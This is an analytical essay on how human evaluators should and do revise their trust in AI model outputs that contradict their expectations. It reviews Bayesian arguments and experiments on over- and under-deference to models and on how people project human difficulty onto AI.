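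Asking more questions won't necessarily correct this error. Over ten questions, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time will disagree with this evaluator about four times. Because she believes she is right 90 per cent of the time, she ends up only 14 per cent sure that the model is reliable, whereas she would be 55 per cent sure if she knew how often she was wrong. Further questions are likely to make her more certain that the model is guessing.

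She could discover the problem by comparing both sets of answers with the truth, but often nobody can tell her what it is. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* presents a formal model of trust in sources for this situation. Many accounts assume that people know how reliable a source is or can find out later, as they can with a pregnancy test. In a criminal trial, the court usually has to judge a witness's reliability without such confirmation, and an evaluator without an answer key is in a similar position.

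In experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants spontaneously revised their view of a source's reliability based on how expected its claim was. Evaluators probably do the same with models, even when they are asked only to mark the answer. Whether they adjust by the right amount depends largely on how well they know their own error rate.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculations rest on three assumptions that are not generally true: the evaluator's errors are independent of the model's, there are only two possible answers, and the model gives no argument for its answer.

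Evaluators and models often make the same mistakes, for instance because both learned from the same textbooks. Suppose the evaluator is right on 60 of 100 questions and the model on 75. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10 questions, only the model is right on 30, and only the evaluator is right on 15, so the model is right in 67 per cent of disagreements. If they share more errors and are both wrong on 20, only the model is right on 20 and only the evaluator on 5, so the model is right in 80 per cent of disagreements. The switching rule still holds, because each additional shared error removes one case where only the model is right and one where only the evaluator is right. But the chance that an agreed answer is right falls from 82 to 73 per cent.

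Contradictions can also depend on each other. If the evaluator has misremembered one fact, the model may contradict her on five questions that all rely on it. She shouldn't lower her opinion of the model five times, since all five contradictions come from her one mistake. Three models trained on much the same data may also give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

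When a question has more than two possible answers, how much to discount a surprising output depends on which wrong answers the model tends to give. Suppose the evaluator is 90 per cent sure of A and gives her second choice, B, the remaining 10 per cent. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time says B. If the model is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers when it is mistaken, it will rarely say B by mistake, so the probability that B is right is 77 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on a two-answer question. This advantage disappears if B is a popular misconception, such as Venus in the planet question, because mistaken models will often give that answer.

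Most outputs come with an argument, and checking it may be the evaluator's only way to tell whether an output that contradicts her expectation is correct. With q = 0.9 and r = 0.75, the odds are three to one against B. Suppose she would find no fault with 90 per cent of arguments for right answers and 30 per cent of arguments for wrong ones. If she finds no fault with the model's argument, B becomes three times as likely relative to A, which makes the odds even. But if the model argues so well that she would find no fault with 80 per cent of its arguments for wrong answers, the same check raises the probability of B only from 25 to 27 per cent.

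An argument should persuade an evaluator only to the extent that it would have been less convincing if the answer were wrong. Many things that persuade people fail this test. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) mention research showing that a message's effect varies with how likeable the speaker is, how the speaker presents it and how well it fits what the audience already believes.

### Is it biased to judge evidence by its conclusion?

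In these calculations, the evaluator thinks worse of an output because it contradicts her. Psychologists have often presented this kind of behaviour as a bias. The classic case is the capital punishment experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Students read one study that supported their view and one that contradicted it. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* The students rated how well the researchers had done each study on a scale from −8 to 8. The 24 supporters of capital punishment gave the study that favoured deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. The 24 opponents gave the study that favoured deterrence −2.1 and the other −0.3. After reading both, each group reported that it had moved further towards its original position.

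Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced graduate students and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports higher in quality when they agreed with the conclusions, and among the graduate students the strength of the effect depended on how strongly they held their beliefs. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them and then judge them to be weaker.

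Some discounting of surprising outputs is defensible. Lord and colleagues had "no real quarrel" with people who think a study is better because it supports what they had reason to expect, and pointed out that it is sensible to doubt reports of herbal cures for cancer. Extra scrutiny can also be a good use of time. In the set of 400 questions, the model was wrong in 90 of the 120 cases where it contradicted the evaluator and in only 10 of the 280 where it agreed with her. But someone who searches longer will find more faults, even in good work. A fault found after ten minutes in an unwelcome argument should therefore count for less than one found in the first minute in a welcome argument, and people may well forget to allow for this.

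Lord and colleagues did object to the next step, in which their students used their slanted ratings to become more confident in the beliefs that had slanted the ratings. This looks circular, and it conflicts with the intuition that two opposing studies should cancel out.

Hahn and Harris (2014) call this intuition the "neutral evidence principle" and think it is too simple. They define bias as a systematic deviation from accuracy, so they don't think an effect of prior beliefs on judgement is enough to show bias. Prior beliefs summarise past evidence, and someone who sets them aside will usually be less accurate. Two opposite reports also needn't have equal weight if the reader trusts one source more. Hahn and Harris argue that most research on motivated reasoning hasn't established bias in this sense. In their examples from research on optimism, simulated people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly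 produce the same pattern that researchers had taken as a sign of bias.

Researchers who argue that discounting a surprising output can be correct don't claim that people are fully rational, and they expect people to fail stricter numerical tests. In an experiment that Ward Edwards reported in 1968, participants knew that one bag held 70 per cent red chips and the other 30 per cent. Twelve draws from one of the bags produced eight red chips and four blue. The probability that they came from the mostly red bag was 97 per cent, but most participants said about 70 per cent. Participants changed their minds too little even though they had no stake in the answer and no reason to distrust the draws.

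Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, defend even the step that Lord and colleagues criticised. They first prove that if two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and disagree only about which hypothesis is true, the evidence must move their beliefs in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about. For example, two people look at an unfinished chess game and agree that White is winning. One thinks Smith is playing White and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about which of the two is the better player.

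In the capital punishment study, the extra factor could be what experts believe. Suppose studies usually find the truth when the expert consensus is correct, but are equally likely to find either result when it is wrong, because researchers lean towards the results they expect. Two conflicting studies would then suggest that the consensus is wrong. Jern and colleagues imagine Alice, who is 80 per cent sure that capital punishment deters crime and equally sure that most experts disagree with her. She concludes from the conflict that the experts are probably wrong, so her confidence should rise, to 88 per cent by the paper's figures. Bob, who holds the opposite views, should become more confident that capital punishment doesn't deter crime.

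An evaluator may know that her answer is unpopular and think that models repeat popular mistakes. If two models then contradict her answer, she may reasonably become surer of it. But she needs independent grounds for her view of the models. If she adopts that view only after seeing the outputs, she could use it to defend any answer.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students in the original study reasoned like Alice, only that the data can't rule it out. To test whether people ever do, they gave 417 online participants a medical problem. A chart showed how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and participants said which class a patient's disease probably belonged to. They then saw two test results that contradicted each other. In one condition, the result that fitted their initial judgement named a common disease and the other named a rare one, so they had good reason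 to dismiss the second and become more certain of their judgement. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent became more certain, against 22 per cent in a control condition where the tests named only the class. Participants' prior beliefs therefore made the correct response more common, but without the question about accuracy, the most common response was still to become less certain, which was wrong in this case.

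It also isn't clear how often mixed evidence polarises people. Guess and Coppock repeated the capital punishment study with 118 people online and found the same biased ratings of the studies and the same self-reported shifts in attitude. But the original design had no control group. When they randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence, so people can apparently call a study bad and still learn something from it. They add that no replication has found polarisation when it measured attitudes before and after instead of asking people how much they had changed. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe polarisation as real but infrequent.

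No set of background beliefs can justify becoming more confident whatever the evidence turns out to be. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green. A rater who believes the answer to a question is Venus would make the same mistake if she became surer when the model answered "Venus", because its answer matched hers, and also when it answered "Mercury", because she took that as a sign that the model was hopeless. If one answer should raise her confidence, the other should lower it. A researcher could test for this by randomly assigning raters to see either an agreeing or a contradicting output and checking whether both groups become more confident.

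### Dismissing every startling claim

Some experts recommend simply dismissing surprising claims. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who wrote in 1988 that he and most other scientists had found they were right 95 per cent of the time if they dismissed all claims of great new discoveries out of hand. Data analysts have a similar saying, called Twyman's law after the market researcher Tony Twyman, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. If a company's number of users seems to double overnight, the most likely explanation is a fault in the software that counts them.

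Both are base-rate arguments. Real discoveries and overnight doublings are rare, while mistakes are common, so most reports of them are mistakes. In the formula, q is very high and r isn't high enough to make up for it. Muller's 95 per cent is an impression from experience, not a count, but the reasoning is sound.

If five out of 100 surprising claims are true, someone who dismisses them all is right 95 times but misses every discovery. If she can check claims instead, checking all 100 is worthwhile as long as one discovery is worth more than 20 checks. Twyman's law is more useful as a reason to look for an error in a surprising figure than as a reason to discard it, since an analyst who looks and finds no error has learned something.

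Such a rule can lead people to ignore good evidence, as happened with the iridium evidence for a meteor impact that Luis Alvarez and his colleagues published in 1980. At a later conference that Alvarez attended, palaeontologists discussed mass extinctions and nobody mentioned iridium. By Muller's reckoning the odds favoured ignoring it, but the impact theory is now accepted.

Whether an evaluator should discount a surprising output also depends on the model's accuracy, which can change. If she is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and the model is right 75 per cent of the time, it will contradict her 300 times and be correct in 75 of those cases, so she will be right to reject three-quarters of its contradictions. A newer model that is right 95 per cent of the time will contradict her only 140 times but be correct in 95 of those cases, so she will be wrong to reject about two-thirds of them.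 If she never checks which of them was correct, she will notice only that the newer model disagrees with her less often.

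## Experiments in which the model disagrees with the evaluator

Evaluators seldom learn whether they were right to reject an output. Researchers can check this by asking questions whose answers they already know. In most of these experiments, a participant answers a question and states how confident she is. She then sees a model's answer, sometimes with an argument for it, and gives her answer and confidence again. The researchers can then count how often participants switch to or from the correct answer and measure changes in confidence.

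The models in these experiments are usually better at the task than the participants, but the models still make many mistakes. Participants follow the models too readily in some experiments and not readily enough in others.

### Following a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers and was hard for anyone without training in the subject. The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

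In Study 1, 192 online participants each answered four questions, one from each subject. The model had answered exactly three of the four correctly in earlier testing. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then questioned the model, typically for about seven minutes per question, and gave their probabilities again. The instructions suggested ways to catch the model's mistakes, such as restarting the conversation and asking about the same fact again.

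Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before they talked to the model and 71 per cent of the time afterwards. They would have scored 75 per cent if they had copied the model's original answers.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of where participants lost accuracy. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. Given the overall score, participants must have answered correctly about 82 per cent of the 576 questions that the model had got right. So they gained 72 correct answers by departing from the model's original answer and lost about 103.

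Participants weren't responsible for all of that gain. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the wrong answer before the conversation but supported the right one during it, and it may also have changed to a wrong answer on other questions. In 40 cases, participants noticed contradictions in the model's responses, worked out the right answer from the information in them, or both. The other 12 were mostly lucky guesses and slips.

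Recchia and colleagues measured changes in participants' confidence on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, and a given piece of evidence should move everyone by the same amount on this scale, wherever they start. On average, participants moved towards the model's original answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Those shifts would take someone from 50 per cent to about 82 and 69 per cent respectively. So participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but wrong answers still persuaded them on average.

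Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two model-generated arguments, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the other half (1.07 against 1.60). In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the planned test showed no reliable gain from the arguments. The arguments also didn't measurably improve participants' ability to tell when the model was right. They seem to have made people more sceptical of the model in general, which helps when it is wrong. This scepticism should also lower accuracy when the model is right, though Recchia and colleagues didn't find that it did.

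The paper is inconsistent about which model Study 1 used. In the study's introduction, Recchia and colleagues name gpt-4-0613, but in the method section and an appendix they name GPT-3.5. Participants talked to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, so GPT-3.5 is almost certainly correct. Study 2 used gpt-4-0613. Both models date from 2023.

In Study 2, participants could check the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, they gave a probability, read the model's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a third. About half of them, the intervention group, also received a list, generated by the same model, of things to look up that might help them test the answer.

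The intervention group was right on 73 per cent of the questions and the control group on 74 per cent. Ten other people, who did web research without seeing any AI output, also scored 73 per cent.

The lists may have done slight harm. In the first of two waves, people who received them were less accurate than the control group (72 against 74 per cent). Across both waves, they moved less towards the model's answer than the control group did when it was right, but no less when it was wrong. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

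The model's answers and answers reached through 20 minutes of research were each right about three-quarters of the time. Combining them should have produced better results than it did, unless both were wrong on the same questions or participants didn't use one to correct the other. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants didn't use one to correct the other. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than when they first read it, even when it was wrong. This was also true in the second wave, where participants earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

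### Did participants find what they expected to find?

Recchia and colleagues interpret this rise in confidence as confirmation bias. On their account, participants expected the model to be right and may have become surer whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, an answer to a legal question might state a rule correctly and then misapply it. A participant who looks up the rule and finds it stated correctly may become surer of the answer without checking how the rule was applied.

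If participants had known how much weight their findings deserved, research should on average have lowered their log-odds for the model's answer across all the questions where the model was wrong, even though research can mislead a careful person on any single question. It didn't, so they were misjudging the evidence. Seeing the model's answer first may not be the reason, since the questions may have been unusually misleading. For example, if most websites state a general rule and leave out an exception, the model may have learned the wrong answer from the same kind of page that later seemed to confirm it.

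A larger group of people who did the research without seeing the model's answer would help separate these explanations, but only if the experimenters looked beyond total scores. The following results are invented and assume 48 questions, of which the model gets 36 right.

| Group | Right where the model is right (of 36) | Right where the model is wrong (of 12) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the model's answer | 31 | 4 | 35 |
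| Research only, misleading sources | 31 | 4 | 35 |
| Research only, sound sources | 26 | 9 | 35 |

All three groups score 73 per cent. In the second row, people who haven't seen the model's answers make as many mistakes on the 12 difficult questions as the first group, which has seen them, so the sources probably caused the mistakes. In the third row, people who haven't seen the model's answers usually get those 12 questions right. That would mean that seeing the answers caused the first group's mistakes on those questions but helped them on the other 36.

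The existing group of ten is too small to support a firm conclusion. Its members' scores ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, so the true average could plausibly be between about 64 and 82 per cent. They also weren't part of the randomised experiment.

The best test would compare how far log-odds move during the research between people who have seen the model's answer and people who haven't. Those who have seen it can reasonably start with more confidence in it, but reading the same web pages should then shift their log-odds no further than anyone else's. If their log-odds do move further towards the model's answer, seeing it has probably changed how they search or interpret the results.

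Hiding the answer from evaluators might not remove such an effect. Recchia and colleagues point out that an evaluator can often guess what the model would say. For instance, someone judging whether a powerful model is truthful about its own goals knows what it will claim.

### Moving too little and too far

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) used a much simpler task to collect many more responses. DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means whatever produces an AI's recommendations. They showed 377 people in the US photographs of 160 faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", without giving reasons, and participants could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

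The AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. Participants were right 62 per cent of the time before seeing its recommendation and 66 per cent afterwards. They left their estimate unchanged in 79 per cent of cases, and 32 participants never changed an estimate. Yet when a participant and the AI favoured different answers, the AI was right about 69 per cent of the time, a figure calculated from their accuracy scores and how often they agreed. If participants had always followed the AI, their accuracy would have risen by about 14 percentage points instead of four.

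How much evaluators changed their estimates depended on how sure they had been. They hardly changed a near-certain estimate when the AI agreed with it. The table shows the average results when the AI disagreed.

| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Second estimate | Estimate by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |
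| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule from the AI's actual error rates. The AI displayed "More likely Over 21" for 82.5 per cent of the people who were over 21 and for 30 per cent of those who weren't. By this standard, participants revised their judgements too much when they had been nearly certain and too little when they had been unsure.

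But the standard takes people's first estimates at face value, even though they were often inaccurate. The median participant's first estimates had a Brier score of about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. Many of the near-certain estimates must have been wrong, so it may have been sensible to back away from them when the AI disagreed. The standard also assumes that the AI's mistakes were independent of what the participant saw in the same photograph.

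A simple rule describes most of this behaviour. If the AI's recommendation is on the participant's side of 50 per cent, she keeps her estimate, and if it isn't, she moves her estimate part of the way towards 50 per cent. Kovach and colleagues found that this rule captured 91 per cent of the predictable variation in the data, compared with 42 per cent for a flexible version of Bayes' rule, although the flexible version described about a third of the participants better. Someone who followed the simple rule exactly would become less sure whenever the AI contradicted her but would never switch sides.

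Half of the participants learned in advance that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time and did better than most people. This made almost no difference to how far they moved, perhaps because they already expected the AI to be roughly that accurate. The other half guessed afterwards that it was right 67 per cent of the time. But the people who had read the correct figure put it at only 68 per cent, so they had apparently forgotten it or didn't believe it.

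Professionals can also give an AI too little weight. Kovach and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's estimates of the probability that a patient had conditions such as pneumonia. On average, the estimates did not improve the radiologists' performance. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the radiologists underweighted the AI's estimates and also ignored the overlap between their own information and the AI's. For example, an ambiguous shadow on an X-ray can cause both the radiologist and the AI to err.

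Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data and found suggestive evidence of the pattern they had seen with the photographs. When the AI was fairly certain, radiologists moved further from extreme estimates that it contradicted than from intermediate ones. Recchia and colleagues also cite Emely Rosbach and colleagues, who observed confirmation bias when people used AI in pathology, so expertise may not protect an evaluator from accepting too much AI output either.

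### Moving away from the model's answer

People's views sometimes shift away from the position an output takes. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people in the US to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, each before and after reading an AI response. The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this, and their accuracy on those claims rose from 63 to 80 per cent. But in 19.3 per cent of all trials, participants moved away from the AI's position, for example by becoming less sure of a claim it supported or surer of one it rejected.

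In many of these trials, participants had misread the response. When the researchers asked which side the AI was on, participants answered wrongly in about 10 per cent of trials. They moved away from the AI's actual position in 75 per cent of those trials and in 13 per cent of the others. They moved away from the position they thought the AI had taken in only 12.2 per cent of trials. A researcher who doesn't check how people have understood an output could therefore mistake a misreading for resistance.

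Wu and colleagues also varied how confident the responses sounded, from "I'm not sure" to "undoubtedly". The counts they report for moves away from the AI work out at 22.7 per cent of trials for low confidence, 17.6 per cent for medium and 17.5 per cent for high. This supports the conclusion in their discussion that people are more likely to move away from an AI that sounds unsure. However, one passage in their results says that such moves were more likely with medium confidence than with low, and gives a rate of 45.1 per cent for high confidence. The passage is probably a copying error, because it repeats the exact statistics for an earlier result about how often people switched sides.

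These figures may slightly understate resistance, because Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. The AI was always right about those claims, so this could have removed some of the people most inclined to reject its answers.

People with stronger initial beliefs switched less often in this experiment and also moved less on average. That seems to conflict with the results for the photographs, where people moved furthest when the AI contradicted a near-certain estimate. Part of the explanation may be that Wu and colleagues' average includes trials where the AI agreed with the participant, and someone who is already nearly certain has little room to become more certain. The lower rate of switching is easier to reconcile with the photograph results, because a person can move a long way from near-certainty and still favor their original answer.

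Evaluators may also resist an output because of what accepting it would commit them to. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed lie-detecting AI, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants answered on the same scale. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that they were right 54 per cent of the time for some participants and 89 per cent for others.

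When the AI judged an account to be a lie, participants rated it on average 19 points out of 100 more truthful than the AI did, but when the AI judged an account to be true, they rated it only 5 points less truthful. The more confident the AI was that an account was a lie, the further participants' ratings were from its own. Even participants with the 89 per cent AI rated the accounts it called lies 17 points more truthful than it did.

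This made their judgements less accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured how well people separated true accounts from false ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Participants with the more accurate AI scored 0.76, while the AI scored 0.90. Those with the less accurate AI scored 0.57, about the same as the AI's 0.54. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a lie-detecting algorithm was right 69 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its predictions.

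Unlike in the other experiments, participants saw the AI's verdict before giving any answer of their own, so it is hard to say how often they rejected it. If the AI is 95 per cent sure that an account is a lie and a participant is 80 per cent sure, they agree, but the difference still counts as a deviation of 15 points. More extreme verdicts leave more room for such differences, which could partly explain why deviations grew with the AI's confidence. The contrast between accusations and other verdicts needs a different explanation, such as a general tendency to believe what people write, which would produce it even among participants who paid little attention to the AI.

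### Why people defer too much in some experiments and too little in others

Whether people seem to defer too much or too little to a model depends partly on which cases researchers look at. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants ended up with a wrong answer on 120 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, which looks like too much deference, and on about 103 of the 576 it got right, which looks like too little.

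The tasks also differ in how strong people's opinions are at the start. Few people have a view on Lojban grammar, and before the conversation participants in that study gave the model's answer only a 53 per cent chance on average, so they had little opinion to defend. But anyone can form an impression of a face, and participants in the photograph experiment typically did so in about four seconds. Many were nearly certain, although they were right only 62 per cent of the time.

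Under the switching rule, an evaluator should defer according to how accurate she is, but she can judge her accuracy only by how confident she feels. In the photograph experiment, people who were more confident in their own estimates gave the AI less weight, and people who thought the AI was more accurate gave it more. An earlier study by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, which used the same photographs, found that among people of equal ability, the benefit of AI assistance depended on how well they knew their own ability.

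The form of the output probably matters too. The participants who deferred most could question the model or read its reasoning, while those with the photographs saw only a short label. When Wu and colleagues randomly varied the amount of detail in their responses, people were more likely to switch after reading several facts, statistics and citations than after reading a single fact. The outputs in most real evaluation work are closer to the detailed responses.

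Information about the model's reliability made less difference than one might expect. It had almost no effect in the photograph experiment. In the lie-detection experiment, raising the AI's accuracy from 54 to 89 per cent reduced the average departure from its accusations only from 22 points to 17. Recchia and colleagues' participants had a general warning that the model was sometimes wrong. Gorman's participants used a similar warning to dismiss results that contradicted their hypotheses, but Recchia and colleagues' participants mostly did not, perhaps because they had no hypothesis to defend.

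People may have resisted accusations in particular because mistakenly accusing someone of lying can do serious harm. Most of what people say is also true, so outside the laboratory it makes sense to demand strong evidence before making an accusation. Loconte and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, along with participants' tendency to overestimate their own skill at spotting lies. They also describe an experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues in which people were less willing to make accusations without an AI's support. Participants who chose to see the AI's predictions followed its accusations more often than those who were shown them without being given a choice. A safety reviewer who has to report an output as dangerous may feel a similar reluctance, but these experiments didn't test that.

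Little of this seems specific to AI. People also tend to underweight advice from other people. Kovach and colleagues report that participants in a study by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues adjusted their estimates in much the same way whether identical advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

How much these errors reduce performance depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but usually did better than either alone when the people were better.

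In a 2022 experiment by Sam Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants did well simply by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy doesn't require anyone to evaluate the model's argument, and it beats the model only while people know things that the model doesn't. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that people can catch a model's mistakes by cross-examining it.

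## Experiments on what people expect models to be able to do

An output can surprise an evaluator who has no view about the answer, because it doesn't fit what she expects the model to be able to do. She can't test the model on everything, so she infers from a few outputs how it will do on other questions. Such inferences usually work with people. A student who can't add fractions, for example, will probably fail calculus, but models don't always follow this pattern.

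### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of how it will answer another. They used 16,347 questions from two benchmarks, covering 79 tasks that included law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Online participants first estimated the probability that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions.

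Most randomly chosen pairs did not change people's minds. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and mostly used those pairs in the next round. They collected 18,972 examples in total. Because the researchers favored pairs likely to change people's minds, the examples show what kinds of inference people make but overstate how often people make them.

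People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time. A simpler method based only on whether the LLM's first answer was right succeeded 60 per cent of the time, so the content of the questions matters too. One participant explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

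People revised their beliefs about a model more often after errors than after successes. For 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted that participants would revise their beliefs 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after a right one, which matches a pattern in the survey data. For example, people are unlikely to change their view of a model's knowledge of chemistry if it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but they are more likely to if it answers incorrectly.

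This asymmetry may be rational. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering a test question correctly. If her beliefs are consistent, the rise in her opinion of the model after a success and the fall after a failure must be equal when weighted by their probabilities, so 0.8 × rise = 0.2 × fall. A failure should therefore lower her opinion four times as much as a success raises it. If she had given the model only a 20 per cent chance, a success should have the larger effect. Vafa and colleagues counted how often people changed their minds, not by how much, but anyone who expects models to be right has good reason to give more weight to the models' errors.

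### How a better model can get worse results

Vafa and colleagues are mainly interested in how people act on these beliefs. They imagine two models that can answer every arithmetic question. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who understands the first model gives it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The second model gets a third of them wrong, although it can answer everything the first model can and more.

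To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared people's estimated beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. A model scored higher when people were confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. The researchers also varied the penalty for mistakes, which corresponds to how sure a user must be before relying on the model. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight when users needed to be 50 or 90 per cent sure, but lowest when they needed to be 99 per cent sure.

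That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score at the 99 per cent setting depends almost entirely on how much people doubted wrong answers. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392, so people gave wrong answers a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right, whichever model produced them. The beliefs were also estimates from BERT, and the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. A safer conclusion is that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models.

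The models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Vafa and colleagues also expect people's inferences to change as people learn more about what models can do. The calculus example doesn't depend on any particular model, though. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but each mistake can do more damage if users have stopped checking for them.

In a smaller experiment with chemistry and logic questions, participants judged answers without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. Their predictions about what the same source would get right were more accurate for people than for models. Participants seem to have generalised in a way that suits people better than it suits models.

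### Expecting models to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit "human projection". In their account, people think of an AI as having a single level of ability, so that passing a hard test is strong evidence of high ability and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. They also judge what is hard for the AI partly by what is hard for people:

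perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

If λ is 1, the evaluator assumes that exactly the same things are hard for the AI as for people, and if it is 0, she knows what is actually hard for the AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT's performance with people's predictions of it on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82 per cent of the problems right, and its accuracy was about the same on problems people found easy as on those they found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to get about 90 per cent of the easiest problems right and 65 per cent of the hardest. Their average prediction of 80 per cent was close to its actual score, but they wrongly expected it to do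 worse on problems that people found harder.

Participants also saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem, with a note on whether it was correct, and then revised their prediction for another problem. In the paper's regression estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised the prediction by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered the prediction by about five points more than a failure on a hard one.

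The difficulty of the problem mattered more after successes than after failures. This is consistent with the finding that people react more often to errors, because that finding concerns whether people react at all. The difference in the effect of difficulty may not hold generally. Participants had to predict results only for hard problems, and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that they may have seen a success on another hard problem as especially relevant.

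Evaluators' ratings also depend on what kind of mistake an AI makes. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI for spotting people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone whom a human would easily have seen lowered it by about 12 more. Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar when they showed about 900 parents and expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Asked for the best brand of car seat, the chatbot might explain where to install one or recommend baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but trust fell 75 per cent further after stranger mistakes like the baby food answer. Only 39 per cent of the participants who saw those mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared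 with 49 per cent of the others. The chatbot usually gave useful answers, so a strange mistake was a poor guide to its overall quality.

Projection can be a reasonable starting point for people who know little about an AI, because in many subjects it may well do worse on the problems that people find hard. But projection can persist after a lot of contrary evidence. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems one at a time to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI got 66 per cent of both easy and hard problems right, while people got 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like presentation, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it both kinds, compared with 15 per cent when it appeared as a "black box".

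The second group was also more likely to choose the best policy (73 against 55 per cent), but these results come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box presentation also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems people find hard.

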